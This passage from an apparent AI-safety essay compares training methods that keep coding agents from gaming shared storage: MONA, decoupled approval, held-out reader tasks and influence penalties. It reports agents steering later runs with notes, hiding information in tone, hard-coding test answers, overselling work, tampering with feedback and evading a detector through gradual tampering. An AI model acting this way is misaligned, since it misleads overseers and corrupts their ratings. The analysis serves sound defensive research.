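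In theory, the MONA agent is optimal if approval equals the later reward that the best possible policy would earn. If approval instead equals what an expert would earn from that point on, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But the proofs take the reward function as given, so an agent that is optimal under it exploits any weaknesses in that function. In the coding example, approval that perfectly forecasts later scores leads the agent to write the steering note.

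For code, the task loss depends on what a reviewer can foresee. In Pan and colleagues' scheduling program, a reviewer would give the developers' module-wide fix more credit than the agent's narrower one only if the reviewer expected later code to need the names that the agent's fix left out.

Approval also gives the agent an incentive to influence the overseer. A coding agent could oversell a refactor in the description it submits with the code. Asking the agent to explain its work may help the overseer understand it, but also makes it easier for the agent to mislead them. MONA doesn't prevent exploits that fit within a single step, either. In the programming environment, the agent could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. A designer therefore has to keep each run short enough for the overseer to judge.

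An overseer might try to improve the estimate by consulting a prediction market, where traders bet on the result. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and bet on a high reward without telling the overseer why. The overseer would then approve the hidden message without knowing it was there. At the extreme, the overseer could wait for the real outcome and pass it back as approval, which would be ordinary reinforcement learning. *MONA* does not settle how much approval can depend on outcomes before the protection fails, and *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* examines that question.

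*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also notes the loss of performance and warns that a very capable agent could still exploit approval. It says that most related proposals had not been tested in frontier systems and describes MONA's method as a notable exception. But MONA's tests used only two steps per episode, and shared storage can connect hundreds of runs.

### Rating an action the agent did not take

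If the overseer's instructions are in the repository that the agent edits, the agent could raise its approval by rewriting them. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, address this by having the overseer rate a different action from the one the agent takes. At each step, they draw two actions independently from the agent's policy. The agent carries out one, and the overseer rates the other, called the *query*. Training then makes the query more or less likely according to its rating.

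Suppose honest work deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next rating. If the overseer rates the action taken, honest work gets 1 and tampering gets 10. With a separate query, the ratings are as follows.

| Action taken | Rating if the query is honest work | Rating if the query is tampering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest work | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 11 | 10 |

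Honest work rates one point higher whichever action the agent takes, so training favours it. Uesato and colleagues prove that if tampering adds the same amount to every rating, the average training update is the same as it would be without tampering.

A coding agent could write two commits independently from the same starting point. The designer would merge one, and a reviewer would rate the other. If the merged commit contained an instruction to mark generously, the other commit would get the generous mark. This decoupling stops a commit from inflating its own rating, but it doesn't restore any reward by itself. For that, the reviewer still has to credit the refactor with *x* and the note with *y*.

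Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks records the agent's feedback, and the agent can tamper with the feedback by moving the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
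| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning from feedback the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from short-sighted training on approval. Agents trained this way without decoupling tampered only when they came across the blocks while collecting apples. A coding agent would have a similar opportunity if its task required opening the reviewer's instructions. The results are averages of only two training runs. The simulated overseer was also unusually well informed, since its ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards.

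The proof does not cover what the paper calls *self-aggrandizing* actions, which raise the ratings only of actions like themselves. For example, reviewers might read in a merged file that every good commit includes advice on passing the tests. They would then rate commits with steering notes higher than commits without them, and training would favour the notes. The method also assumes that the overseer judges the query accurately, so a misleading description can still lead to undeserved credit.

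Overseers may find it harder to rate an action that nobody took, because they have to imagine its consequences. This is less of a problem with a repository, where they can apply the second commit to a copy and run it.

### Trying later tasks on a copy

A designer can also test the work's later value instead of asking an overseer to estimate it. When the run ends, the designer copies the repository, including the new work. A fixed model, the *reader*, then uses the copy to attempt several tasks that the agent has never seen, and its results count towards the agent's score. The results of real later runs do not count, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive over those runs. If the refactor makes the reader's tasks easier, the agent is again rewarded for it, even if no overseer would have foreseen the benefit.

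*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) shows how counting later tasks can reward preparation. A robot has to move a block to a red region, and its next task will need a blue region to be clear. A planner that considers only the current task leaves a white block in the blue region, so the robot has to move it again later. A planner that includes the expected cost of later tasks puts the white block in a white region instead, which takes slightly more effort at first.

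*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) uses later tasks mainly to discourage damage. The agent gets an extra reward for how quickly it could complete a randomly chosen future task from the state it leaves behind. If the task would take *n* steps, the reward is proportional to γⁿ, where γ is slightly less than 1. An agent that breaks a vase loses the reward for every future task that needs the vase.

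This reward also gives the agent a reason to interfere with other people. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a person who will eat it. The agent takes the dish off because some future task might involve it. The equivalent in a repository would be stopping a maintainer from deleting an old module.

To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a second agent that starts the future task from the state that a default policy, such as doing nothing, would have produced. If the second agent needs *n*′ steps, the reward depends on whichever agent is slower:

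γ^max(*n*, *n*′).

The agent then gains nothing by saving the sushi, because the person eats it by default. With exact calculations, this version left the sushi alone and avoided damage in the other tests. When a neural network estimated the values, the agent still caused about one side effect per episode in the hardest test, compared with three without the additional reward.

But the correction also removes the reward for improvements, because it caps the reward at what the agent would get by doing nothing. Suppose a later task would take 10 steps if the agent did nothing, 5 after a refactor and 20 after a careless deletion. The reward is γ¹⁰ for either doing nothing or refactoring, and γ²⁰ for the deletion. To restore the refactor's reward, the designer has to remove the cap, which brings back the incentive to interfere.

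### Why the reader can still be steered

The agent can earn reward by influencing the reader of its text, as *MONA* demonstrates with the loan task. The experimenters had a frozen model make the final decision and used that decision as approval for the rewritten application. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own future self, but it still learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewrite. The frozen model responded to the tone, although nobody had trained it to.

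A note that steers the reader will probably also steer real later runs, especially if they use the same model. The agent has no incentive to influence those runs, but training teaches it to write notes that influence them.

In the coding example, the credit for steering depends on how the designer grades the reader. If the designer uses the same weak tests as in the real later runs, a steering note can earn up to 8 points. With thorough hidden tests, the note should earn nothing, and it may lower the score if it distracts the reader from sound work.

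The designer also has to keep changing the tasks. If the same tasks came up throughout training, the agent could learn to leave solutions to them in the repository. This would help the reader and earn reward without making the code easier to maintain.

### Putting a price on influence

A penalty lets the agent influence later runs but lowers its reward for doing so. The designer multiplies a measure of the influence by a weight and subtracts the result from the full reward. If the weight is low, the agent can still gain reward from influence, and if it is high, the agent may give up useful work to avoid the penalty.

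Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, apply this idea to simulated users whose preferences change with what they see. They compare each user's preferences with two references, called *safe shifts*: the user's initial preferences and those the user would develop under random recommendations. The penalty depends on how much less the user would value the chosen items under those references. The training objective gives equal weight to the items' value under the user's actual preferences and under each reference.

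| Recommender | Value under actual preferences (engagement) | Value under initial preferences | Value under preferences after random recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |

The penalty reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30 per cent, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. With the penalty, users mostly chose items they would also have valued without the recommender's influence. The short-sighted recommender also shifted preferences, though less and without planning to. A penalty, unlike a cut, can discourage such side effects. The experiment tested only equal weights, so it doesn't show how much engagement a smaller penalty would have preserved.

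In the coding example, the effect of the weight depends on whether the designer penalizes all later gains or only unwanted ones. The table shows which option the agent chooses in each case.

| Weight | Penalty on all later gains | Penalty on unwanted gains only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | Patch with steering note | Patch with steering note |
| 0.5 | Patch with steering note | Sound refactor |
| 0.75 | Patch with steering note | Sound refactor |
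| 1 | Quick patch | Sound refactor |

If the penalty applies to all later gains, the agent won't refactor at any weight. A weight of 1 gives the same scores as the later-run cut, and lower weights favour steering, which has the larger later gain. If the penalty applies only to unwanted gains, the agent refactors once the weight exceeds about 0.44. But if it can add a steering note to the refactor, it will do so until the weight exceeds about 0.94. A weight of 0.94 has the same effect as a split that lets 6 per cent of the steering gain through.

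A real measure would probably fall between these two. Suppose it attributes 2 points of influence to the refactor and 8 to the note. The agent refactors if the weight is between about 0.58 and 2. Below that range it writes the steering note, and above it the agent makes the quick patch to avoid the penalty. Most of the benefit therefore comes from making the measure more accurate, since adjusting the weight can't help if the measure treats both kinds of influence alike.

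A penalty also rewards the agent for avoiding detection. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector that caught every case of tampering by an ordinary agent. When they used this detector to penalise a new agent, the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and ended up tampering in 84 per cent of episodes. A coding agent could similarly learn to spread its steering over many small comments.

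Carroll and colleagues warn that a penalty based only on people's initial preferences would encourage a system to stop them from changing their minds. Similarly, a penalty that compared the repository with a frozen copy could reward an agent for undoing a maintainer's changes.

### What each method requires

| Method | What the designer needs | Useful work that regains its reward | Unwanted influence that can return |
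| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overseer's estimate | An overseer who values good work and recognises steering | Benefits the overseer can foresee | Persuasion of the overseer |
| Decoupled approval | The same kind of overseer, and tampering that affects all ratings equally | Benefits the overseer can foresee | Misleading descriptions and self-aggrandizing actions |
| Held-out later tasks | Copies of the store, new tasks and thorough tests | Benefits that appear in the reader's results | Steering that works on the reader |
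| Penalty on influence | A measure that separates wanted from unwanted influence | All later benefits, less any charge on them | Influence that brings in more than it costs |

The penalty has the most demanding requirement, which is an accurate measure of the unwanted gains. A designer who could measure them exactly could subtract them from the reward and train on the intended value without a cut. An overseer can make larger errors and still lead the agent to the right choice, but has to review every run. Held-out tasks need less human attention, but each new version of the repository needs its own set of reader runs.

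A designer can also use different methods for different parts of the store. Held-out tasks suit code, because thorough tests can detect many of the benefits of better code. They are less suitable for notes, because notes can steer the reader directly. The designer could instead leave the notes out of the reader's copy and have an overseer judge them.
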